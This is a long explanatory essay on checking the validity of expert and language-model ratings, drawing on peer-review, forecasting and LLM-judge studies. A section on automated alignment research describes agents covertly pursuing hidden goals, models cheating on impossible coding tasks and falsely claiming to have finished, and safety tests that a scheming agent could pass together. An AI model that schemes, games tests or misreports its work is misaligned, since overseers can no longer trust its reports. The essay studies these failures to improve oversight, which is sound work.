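In that case the report should give the scores, the reasons and any evidence that might settle the disagreement. It could say, for example, "Three planners scored this plan 4 because it reaches the most people for the money. Two scored it 2 because it does little for people who can't leave home, and one scored it 3. A trial of the home-visit scheme could show how many of those people it would reach." The trial might change some scores. If the planners still disagree about how much extra to spend on the people who are hardest to reach, the city's elected officials should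 decide.

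## Testing the scores against outcomes that arrive later

A trial of the home-visit scheme would test the planners' judgment as well as the plan. If the planners who gave the plan a 4 expected volunteers to reach most of the people on the list, and the volunteers reach only a third, the city will know that those planners were too optimistic about this plan. After enough trials, it will know whether plans with high scores tend to work better.

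Scores have *predictive validity* if they predict the later result they are meant to predict. To measure it, the organisers record the scores, carry out the work or wait, and then check how closely the results match the scores. They should decide beforehand which result counts, because anyone who checks enough results will find one that matches. The people who measure the result shouldn't know the scores, and ideally neither should the people who carry out the plan, since they may try harder with a plan that scored highly.

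### Research ideas before and after the work

Two linked studies tested expert scores of research ideas against later outcomes. For the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) to write one idea each about prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written which.

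Reviewers gave the AI ideas an average novelty score of 5.64 and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. Their overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but only weakly with feasibility (0.10). The human writers may not have offered their best work, since most of them thought of their idea on the spot.

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out within their preferred topics. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI one. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and they spent an average of 103 hours doing the work and writing a short paper. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

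| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 ideas, that difference could be due to chance. More important for predictive validity, an idea's score before the work was mostly a poor predictor of its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between the excitement scores before and after was moderately negative.

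Reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed when a method barely beat a simple prompt, cost too much to run, or had been tested only against weak alternatives. Some AI ideas also called for more work than anyone could do in three months. One proposal was to have native speakers rate a model's answers, which excited the reviewers, but the researcher who carried it out used an automatic judge to save time and money. Researchers replaced the human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas. Excluding those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

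Part of the fall was probably due to chance in which ideas were selected. Before the experiments, the AI ideas in the second study had scored about 0.5 points higher for effectiveness than AI ideas in general, and the human ideas had scored about 0.3 points lower than human ideas in general. If those differences were only noise in the first reviews, new reviews would have removed them even without any experiments. That could explain up to 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between how much the AI and human ideas' effectiveness scores changed, but not the rest.

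The final scores are also still opinions. Reviewers can use a table of results to score effectiveness after the work is done, but they score novelty on much the same basis as before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, so the size of the drop in its scores is weak evidence about the ideas of current models. The finding that researchers' scores for proposals hardly predicted their scores for finished work seems less likely to depend on the model.

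In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used benchmark results as the outcome, so they didn't need reviewers to judge the finished work. They asked five NLP researchers which of two methods had done better, using pairs that a paper had compared on the same benchmarks. The majority vote was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, no better than a coin toss, though with so few pairs its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4% right.

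The researchers matched their own group's majority 75% of the time, which is only a little better than chance. Each person's vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would match theirs 69% of the time.

An outcome can also be a poor test of the scores. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scored AI-written ideas by whether they resembled papers that came out in the next 30 months and how those papers fared. Ideas that an LLM judge rated as more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29). The judge may overrate ideas that merely sound new, but an excellent idea that nobody else had would also score badly on this measure, so some of the negative correlation may come from the choice of outcome.

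### Two committees and seven years of citations

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35%.

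The committees agreed mostly on rejections. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. They agreed least on the top papers. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, with only 3 in common.

To test whether the scores predicted citations, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citation counts of the 2014 papers seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the average quality score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

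That may be too harsh on the reviewers. Suppose scores had a correlation of 0.3 with citations across all submissions, and the conference accepted exactly the top quarter by score. The accepted papers' scores would have only about half the spread of the full set. Assuming normal distributions, this would reduce the correlation to 0.15 among the accepted papers, and it would be 0.22 among the rejected ones. Statisticians call this effect *restriction of range*. Cortes and Lawrence did find 0.22 among the rejected papers. They found 0.05 among the accepted ones, with a margin of error of about 0.1, so 0.15 is only just within that margin.

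Citations are an imperfect outcome to test scores against, partly because acceptance itself brings readers. Among accepted papers, reviewers' confidence predicted citations (with a correlation of 0.25) better than their quality scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and later attracts citations.

Authors may know something about their papers that reviewers don't. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,342 researchers who ranked their own submissions to the 2023 ICML conference. Among authors with several accepted papers, the papers they ranked first averaged 27.4 citations over the next 16 months, and the ones they ranked last averaged 13.8. Sorting the same authors' papers by the reviewers' final scores gave averages of 25.6 for the top papers and 17.6 for the bottom ones, a gap that could be due to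 chance.

The result held when Su and colleagues accounted for self-citations and for how early a paper appeared online. But authors may promote their favourite paper at talks and among colleagues, which would raise its citations even if it was no better than their others.

### Turning a scenario into forecasts

A scenario needs more preparation before it can be tested, because much of it may be too vague to turn out false. State of AI Report, an annual review that publishes predictions and grades them a year later, requires each prediction to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. Its record is 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, though its own staff grade the predictions.

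Suppose an AI-written scenario about the city's next few years includes the sentence "By the second summer, older residents have come to rely on the phone service." The organisers could turn this into "On the first day of the first red heat alert of 2028, at least 60% of registered residents answer the call, according to the call centre's log." They also need a rule for a summer without a red alert, such as dropping the claim. They should settle the whole list of claims before they know any outcomes, and leave out safe ones, such as July being hotter than March, because these would raise every scenario's score.

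Each planner then gives every claim a probability. The usual way to grade these is the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a claim that either comes true or doesn't,

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability the planner gave, and $o$ is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

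As an illustration, suppose one planner gives the phone claim 80% and another gives it 40%. If 65% of residents answer, the claim is true, so the first planner scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and the second scores 0.36. If only half answer, the claim is false, and they score 0.64 and 0.16.

Planners can't expect to gain by exaggerating. Someone who believes the chance is 80% expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16, from reporting 80%. Claiming certainty would give a worse expected score, 0.20, because they expect to be wrong one time in five.

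One claim provides hardly any evidence, so the organisers should average over many. Claims from the same scenario often come true or fail together, so ten claims from each of ten scenarios provide less evidence than 100 unrelated ones. The Brier score measures how accurate people's probabilities were, not how plausible the scenario was. To test the panel's plausibility scores, the organisers can check whether claims came true more often in scenarios that got a 4 than in scenarios that got a 2.

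Grading claims as true or false hides near misses. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027, made many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also created the scenario, estimated that progress on the predicted measures had been about 65% as fast as the scenario's pace. A count of missed deadlines would not have shown whether progress was a little slow or had stopped.

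### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected forecasts from 169 people on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some forecasters were experts in these fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that now have answers.

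Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability they had given to what actually happened on four tests:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

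If each row counts as a yes-or-no forecast of an event that happened, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. A forecast of 50% on every row would have scored 0.25.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate, so the results don't show that experts forecast better. The experts had also been more optimistic about green technology, where their optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Grading only the AI questions would have rewarded optimism about technology in a period when AI happened to move fast.

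Both groups clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public, whereas Tetlock's political experts had not clearly beaten newspaper readers. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

People's short-term accuracy was unrelated to their views on the risks by 2100. The city could therefore use the accuracy of one summer's forecasts to decide which planners to trust about the next summer, but it would need other reasons to prefer those planners' forecasts for the 2040s.

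### When experimental results do the scoring

AI research produces outcomes much faster than heat planning does, so researchers can test judgment within days. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave language models and human experts eight open-ended problems, such as choosing the best training data for a small language model. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results for everyone, so programming skill shouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

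Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. The model's attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

This is impressive, especially against the best of several experts. The main limit is that the problems came with a clear score, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two older models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with only four problems this could be chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also did not test whether models can pick a problem worth solving.

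On TASTE, by contrast, even the best model was barely better than chance at identifying which proposals researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 performed near chance on TASTE, but it was about as efficient as the best experts on four TasteVal problems, so the difference in results can't be due only to the benchmarks testing different models.

One likely reason is that a model in TasteVal can start with a mediocre idea, see that it fails, and try another, while a model in TASTE has to judge a proposal that nobody has carried out. The goals also differ. TasteVal gives the model a set problem and measures progress on it, but a researcher who compares safety proposals also has to decide which problem matters more, and a model can't learn how researchers weigh that from TasteVal's experiments.

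The researchers' preferences may also be wrong. Wen and colleagues' experts could not predict which method would win, so a model that copied their opinions perfectly would have done no better. Safety researchers may do better in their own field, but TASTE can't show this because it treats their preferences as the correct answer. Somebody could carry out the work described in a sample of the pairs on which models and researchers disagree. That would settle some disagreements about whether a technique works, but not those about whether it was worth trying.

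### Only adopted plans have outcomes

The city will get far fewer outcomes than a conference or a laboratory, because it adopts only one plan and the others are never tested in a heatwave. If the summer goes well, the panel may have chosen the best plan, or any of the ten might have worked. A poor plan can also look excellent in a mild July.

The winning plan will also tend to disappoint, even if the panel has judged well, because a plan that comes first is usually both good and lucky in its raters. Suppose the average plan scores 3 and a single planner gives one plan a 5. With the single-planner reliability of 0.42 from the noise audit, the best estimate of the score that plan deserves is 3 + 0.42 × 2, or about 3.8. If the 5 were an average from six planners, the reliability would be 0.81 and the estimate would be about 4.6. The organisers should compare outcomes with these adjusted scores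 so that they don't blame the panel for ordinary luck.

The city would need about 85 plans to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between scores and results, which is more than it can collect alone. Many cities could pool their scores and results, as long as they measured both in the same way and allowed for differences in weather and population. The pooled scores would still have a restricted range if each city adopted only its panel's favourite. Where several plans are safe and score about equally well, cities could choose among them by lot, so that that choice doesn't depend on how rich or well run a city is.

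NeurIPS got around part of this problem by accepting papers that either committee wanted, unless they had a fatal flaw. In 2021 this let in 92 papers that the conference would otherwise have rejected, so researchers can follow what happens to them. The city shouldn't adopt a plan that its panel thinks is dangerous, but it can test parts of the rejected plans cheaply. On an ordinary weekday, staff could take the telephone scripts from two high-scoring and two low-scoring plans, call 100 randomly chosen residents with each script, and count how many answer and can say where their nearest cooling centre is.

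## Testing the scores when no outcome will arrive

The organisers can test a telephone script by calling residents, but a weekday trial can't show how a plan would perform in a heatwave hotter than any the city has had. They can still test the raters. They can make a change to a plan whose effect on its quality they already know and see whether the scores reflect it, or they can check whether a rater's answers are consistent with each other.

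### Planted flaws

The organisers put a mistake into a copy of a plan and count how many raters report it. For example, the altered copy might send 300 people to a hall that the plan elsewhere says holds 120.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve AI reviewing systems this way. They made three altered copies of each of 30 papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Nearly every copy had four errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a claim about cited work, and one general error, such as methods that don't match the results. The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant.

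The best system caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics, and a different one caught 81% in machine learning. Three leading models given the same one-sentence request for a referee report caught 60.5%, 36.7% and 11.9% of the astrophysics errors. A small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews caught less than 2% in either field. Its size may be the reason, but learning to write like a reviewer evidently didn't teach it to find mistakes.

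A rater could catch every planted flaw by complaining about every sentence, so the systems also reviewed unaltered copies. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about these copies were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Language models made most of the decisions about whether complaints were false, and also decided whether a review had found an error. A person checked the decisions about found errors for only one paper.

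*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI review systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so Litvak started deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, including a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

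People find omissions hard to spot too. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, says clinicians may struggle because they have to recognise what is absent.

Raters may notice a planted flaw but not report it, so a low catch rate can understate what they noticed. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that reported only 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers. In some of the failures, it had noted the error in its log but left it out of the review. The choice of flaw also matters. *FLAWS* (2025) plants errors that undermine a paper's key claims, because errors from a ready-made list may have little to do with the paper's main argument.

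A high score from planners who miss the overcrowded hall is poor evidence that a plan's numbers add up. Catching it shows that they can find that kind of flaw, but perhaps not others. The share of planted flaws they catch gives an estimate of how many real flaws remain only if the real ones are as easy to find as the planted ones. In that case, if a panel catches 70% of planted flaws and reports 14 genuine ones, the estimated total is 14/0.7, or 20, which leaves 6 unfound. Litvak considers a similar calculation for estimating how common each type of error is, and points out that it fails for types that no system can catch.

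### Plans of known quality

A rater can list a flaw and still give the plan a 4, so the organisers should also check whether scores follow quality. To do this, they need plans whose order of quality they already know. Asking another expert for the order wouldn't help, because that expert's judgment would also need checking.

The organisers can test the panel without knowing the correct scores by deliberately damaging a plan. Deleting the staffing rota from a sensible plan makes it worse, whether the original deserved a 3 or a 5. They can then delete the transport arrangements too, and give each version to different planners. If the scores hardly fell, the panel couldn't be trusted with finer distinctions either. A sharp fall would show only that the panel recognises serious damage, which is much easier than choosing between two decent plans, so the test is more informative if some of the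 damage is slight.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

The opposite test changes something irrelevant and checks whether the scores stay the same. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) attributed manuscripts to researchers at either highly ranked universities or invented small institutions. An author's employer may be related to the quality of papers in general, but changing the institution named on a manuscript can't improve its contents.

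The city could have plans rewritten at twice the length without adding content, then have different planners score the two versions of each plan. Given the variances from the noise audit, it would need about 35 plans to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point bonus for length. This assumes that each planner reads as many long versions as short ones, so that differences in leniency cancel out.

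This test can reveal a shared bias, which measures of agreement can't. If every planner is impressed by length, the long versions will have a higher average score. The organisers can then subtract the difference or impose a page limit. If the averages match, the panel has no large bias towards length, but it may have one towards confident language or familiar headings. The rewriter must also avoid making the longer version clearer or burying the important instructions, because either would change the quality as well as the length.

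### Answers that contradict each other

Some mistakes are visible from the answers alone. Suppose a planner gives a 40% chance that enough volunteers will turn up, and a 60% chance that enough will turn up and reach everyone on the list. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, so at least one of the figures must be wrong by 10 percentage points or more, though the contradiction doesn't show which one.

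ACCoRD, a benchmark for language models, tests for contradictions like this on conceptual questions. In one kind of item, one copy of a model gives the probability of A, another copy gives the probability of A and B, and the first must be at least as high as the second. Other items test preferences, which can also conflict. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) that models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types. The researchers checked and approved 567 of them, and only those count towards the index.

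ACCoRD makes up 20% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, a decision-theory test another 20%, and LMCA, the collection of rated arguments described earlier, the remaining 60%. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index. The researchers estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91. They say the best models are also still well below the ceiling on ACCoRD.

Cooper and colleagues treat a model's inconsistency on a set of questions as a reason not to trust its reasoning on them by default. Consistency is a much weaker reason to trust it. A planner who gives a 90% chance that the volunteers will turn up and an 80% chance that they will turn up and reach everyone is consistent, even if volunteers in this city hardly ever turn up. Someone who answers 50% to both questions without reading the plan is also consistent.

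### Bayesian truth serum

Without an answer key, raters have less reason to work hard and may prefer to tell their colleagues what they want to hear. Cooke's test questions can reward good judgment only if similar questions with known answers exist. Two other methods reward raters based only on how their answers compare with other people's.

Drazen Prelec published the first, the *Bayesian truth serum*, in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. In the peer-review example in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), reviewers say whether they would publish a paper and how likely others are to say the same. One part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The other, the information score, rewards answers that turn out more common than people predicted:

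$$\text{information score} = \log_2 \frac{\text{share who gave this answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

The average is a geometric mean. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that 50% of people choose when the prediction was 25%. Its information score is log₂(50%/25%), or 1.

It isn't obvious why this should reward honesty. The reason is that people can treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose the question is whether a plan has a serious staffing flaw, and all the planners start out thinking that either 60% of planners would see one or 20% would, with equal probability (illustrative numbers). Someone who sees a flaw should now consider the first possibility three times as likely as the second, and predict that 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%, will see one. Someone who sees no flaw should predict 33%. If everybody else is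 honest, the information scores are:

| Answer | Score if 60% see a flaw | Score if 20% do | Expected score for a planner who saw a flaw | Expected score for a planner who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flaw" | 0.50 | −0.85 | 0.16 | −0.40 |
| "No flaw" | −0.49 | 0.35 | −0.28 | 0.07 |

Both kinds of planner expect to do better by telling the truth, even a planner who thinks most colleagues disagree.

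*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists the assumptions the proof needs. Respondents must all start with the same expectations, and these must treat every respondent alike. Their impressions must be independent once the true state of opinion is fixed. The group must also be large, which a group of six planners is not. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), the advantage of answering honestly also shrinks when people already know how opinion divides, or when they give the same answer for different reasons. Planners may well do the latter, so it would be better to ask them about one specific flaw than about the plan in general.

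Honesty isn't the only stable outcome either. If all the planners swapped the meanings of "flaw" and "no flaw", they would earn just as much. Such a swap seems unlikely, but it shows that the score depends only on the pattern of answers. In one case from the sycophancy study, which uses the method to train language models, a group received a generous score even though its answers had all collapsed onto one option while its predictions had not.

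Even when it works perfectly, the method only gets people to report what they believe. If a plan relies on phoning people who have no phone, and no planner thinks of this, the planners will all honestly answer "no flaw".

### Reciprocal scoring

In the other method, reciprocal scoring, people predict what a group of skilled forecasters will say. Two teams work separately, and each forecaster's prize depends on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, their own best estimate of the truth is also their best guess at that median.

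Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, first tested whether such a prize motivates people as well as a prize for being right. They asked 1,284 people ten questions with answers due later that month, such as the price of oil and the number of Covid cases in New York. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups:

| Who could win a prize | Median error on best estimates | Median error on full ranges |
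|---|---|---|
| Those closest to the actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Those closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Winners of a random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The errors are in standard deviations from the random-draw group's mean, so lower is better. The first two groups did about equally well on best estimates, and both beat the third. On the full ranges, people who had to match the superforecasters did slightly worse than those aiming for the outcomes.

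This is good evidence that people will make an effort to match a skilled panel. But that panel was competing for accuracy on questions that would soon have answers. If no answer will arrive, the panel also has to be paid for matching somebody, and the experiment didn't test that.

In the second study, two teams with strong forecasting records predicted in August 2020 how many Americans would die of Covid and how much each of 13 policies or bundles of policies would reduce those deaths. Their rankings of the policies for 2020 were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can observe what the policies would have done, but the actual deaths provide a check on the baseline forecasts. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the official count was almost 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and that year's count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September.

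The ranking could be right even so, because a forecaster can underestimate an epidemic but still know which measures slow it. Some later research fits the ranking, although it found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. But the teams' agreement is not enough to make their numbers trustworthy.

Reciprocal scoring depends on forecasters expecting each other to work carefully, and expecting careful work to lead to the same answer. Otherwise they could all answer "0" when asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and collect the full prize. They also must not collude. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters in the second study admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though they estimated the average difference at 15%.

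Knowledge that only one person has is also a problem, because it doesn't help predict the answers of people who lack it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each member of the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, a team of 50 has a 0.5% chance of missing it, while a team of three planners has a 73% chance.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes similar scoring for long-range scenarios and ways of reducing risk, where other feedback is scarce. Shared bias is a particular concern there. If both teams overrate plans that follow the same official guidance, a planner who notices will score higher by predicting the overrating than by correcting it.

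### When human judgment is the problem

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that shared errors could be disastrous in AI safety. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make their successors safe. They assume that the agents aren't deliberately sabotaging the work. Their argument goes roughly like this:

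1. Before each new agent is deployed, developers need an overall safety assessment, meaning a well-calibrated probability that the agent isn't covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
2. Developers can't safely give a powerful agent the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the new agent.
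3. Human judgment is systematically flawed on some of these tasks. Training agents to earn human approval therefore teaches them to make the mistakes that reviewers approve of.
4. The remaining errors will be hard to find. Training removes the ones that reviewers notice, agents make mistakes that people don't expect, and some arguments may be too unfamiliar for anyone to follow.
5. The assessment combines many results that may share an assumption, so it can be badly wrong even if each result is correct within its stated uncertainty.
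6. Other sciences often correct such errors through later experiments, but here the correction may come only after a dangerous agent is in use.

If the third and fourth premises are right, agreement among reviewers could rise as the research gets worse, because the agents are getting better at producing work that reviewers like.

An example shows how much the fifth premise can matter. Suppose, for illustration, that ten tests would each miss a scheming agent half the time. If their failures are independent, all ten miss it about one time in 1,000. If there is a 20% chance that they all rely on the same false assumption and fail together, all ten miss it at least one time in five. Someone who initially gave scheming a 50% chance, and knew that a safe agent always passes, should put the risk after ten clean results at about 0.1% if the failures are independent and 17% if the tests might share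 the false assumption.

The argument about combining evidence seems very strong, since it follows from ordinary probability and applies to human research too. The claim that agents' errors will be harder to find than people's is plausible but has less evidence. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of attempts. Because researchers caught those cases, the tests show that models produce misleading work, but not how much of it gets past reviewers. The argument also leaves open what share of safety research depends on tasks that people judge badly.

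### Three replies

One reply is to split the research into parts that people can check. Zubeldia and colleagues' results support this for some kinds of error. Their system, which has to read the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 27%. The coding agent Claude Code could have fetched the papers but never did. In machine learning, where the models seemed to recall the literature better, requiring the system to read the papers gave no clear advantage.

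Some parts will still need judgment, such as deciding how far results from a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to a much more capable one. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Their main objection is that somebody has to combine the parts again, and existing methods don't handle shared assumptions well. Splitting therefore helps most with errors inside a single result, and much less with the overall assessment.

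Developers could also train agents on questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to questions without them. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, but if those tests miss some kinds of dishonesty, the agent can learn to miss them too. To check whether the skill has carried over, developers would need a way to grade the harder task, which they don't have.

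Bowkis and colleagues suggest substituting either finished projects whose results the agent hasn't seen or questions that specialists can answer but other people can't. With such questions, researchers can measure whether a method helps non-specialists judge work beyond their own knowledge. This seems the most promising way to get evidence, although no substitute can include errors that every specialist would miss.

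The third reply is to judge arguments instead of conclusions, as the raters did for LMCA. A reviewer who finds that a safety argument contradicts itself can reject it without knowing whether the agent is safe. But a reviewer who checks ten arguments one at a time may approve them all without noticing that they share a doubtful premise or that an argument is missing.

All three replies need tests of what reviewers overlook, and Bowkis and colleagues propose one that extends the planted-flaw method to a whole body of research. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team looks for them with AI help. The researchers would record which errors each review method misses. They could also have the second team write an overall safety assessment to see whether the hidden errors change its conclusion.

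## How language models err as judges

Reviewers who use AI to look for hidden errors also need to know which errors the AI tends to make. An LLM judge can score hundreds of heat plans overnight, but if it wrongly favours one kind of plan, it will repeat that error throughout the set.

### From prompt to score

*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts used to have language models judge students' research proposals. The scoring prompt tells the model that it is reviewing a one-page proposal, describes what a 1 and a 5 mean on each of five criteria, and asks it to be fair but critical. It also asks for scores and comments in a fixed, machine-readable format, and ends with the proposal. A separate prompt gives the model all the proposals on one research question and asks it to rank them. This prompt includes the model's own earlier evaluations, which could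 anchor the ranking.

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and for each piece it calculates how probable every possible continuation is. When it scores a heat plan, it might give a 3 a probability of 30%, a 4 60% and a 5 10% (illustrative numbers). The software can pick a score at random according to these probabilities, so the same plan sometimes gets a 3. It can instead always take the most probable score, here a 4, or average the scores weighted by their probabilities, which gives 3.8. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes an early method that estimates such an average by asking GPT-4 for a score 20 times. A setting called *temperature* controls the randomness, and at 0 the model almost always picks the most probable continuation.

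To compare two plans, the prompt includes both, labelled A and B, and the model answers with A, B or a tie.

Judges often give reasons for their verdicts, but the reasons may not match the verdicts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a medical criterion that a reply meets only if it asks no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply made up entirely of questions should fail, but marked the criterion as met. In the response that Han and Kim print, the verdict comes before the explanation, so the model may have been explaining a mistake it had already written.

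### Different verdicts on the same work

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot conversations. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

Newer models can be much more consistent judges. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether AI agents admitted that they had left files unread. Claude gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of 774 cases. That question is narrower than which conversation is better, so the difference isn't all due to the newer model. When Han and Kim had recent models score news summaries from 1 to 5, two runs of the same model gave different scores 24.6% of the time for GPT-6 Luna and 8.6% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5.

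Repeating the judgment and taking the majority verdict helps a little. Haldar and Hockenmaier had models judge whether a summary contradicts its source, and found that using three runs instead of one raised accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3 and by slightly more than two points for each of the other models. Turning off the randomness lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the usual variation between runs. They conclude that this makes judges less accurate, but it seems safer to say that it hides the model's uncertainty without improving its verdicts.

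### Position and length

A judge that compares two plans may favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this bias in 21 judges by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would prefer the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points away from that, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 and Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was 19.2. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so those models might do better or worse with it on.

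A judge that picks the first answer about 50% of the time can still reverse many verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped, because some reversals favor the first position and others the second. For the median judge, swapping the order changed the verdict on 9% of pairs in MT-Bench and 17% in JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct.

The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the plans reversed the second time, and to count a win only if the same plan wins both times. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which swapping the order raised judges' consistency from about 60% to 85%. Swapping doubles the number of calls, and the city would have to treat any pair with a different winner each time as a tie.

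Length seems to matter less than it used to. Studies from around 2023 found that judges clearly favoured longer answers, but for each of these 21 judges the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. Norman and colleagues used only one prompt, and they warn against assuming that the problem has gone away. A judge that rewarded length could also show no correlation if the longer answers in the set happened to be worse. The test that the city planned for its human raters avoids this problem by using the same plan at two lengths, and it works just as well for a model.

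### Leniency without an answer key

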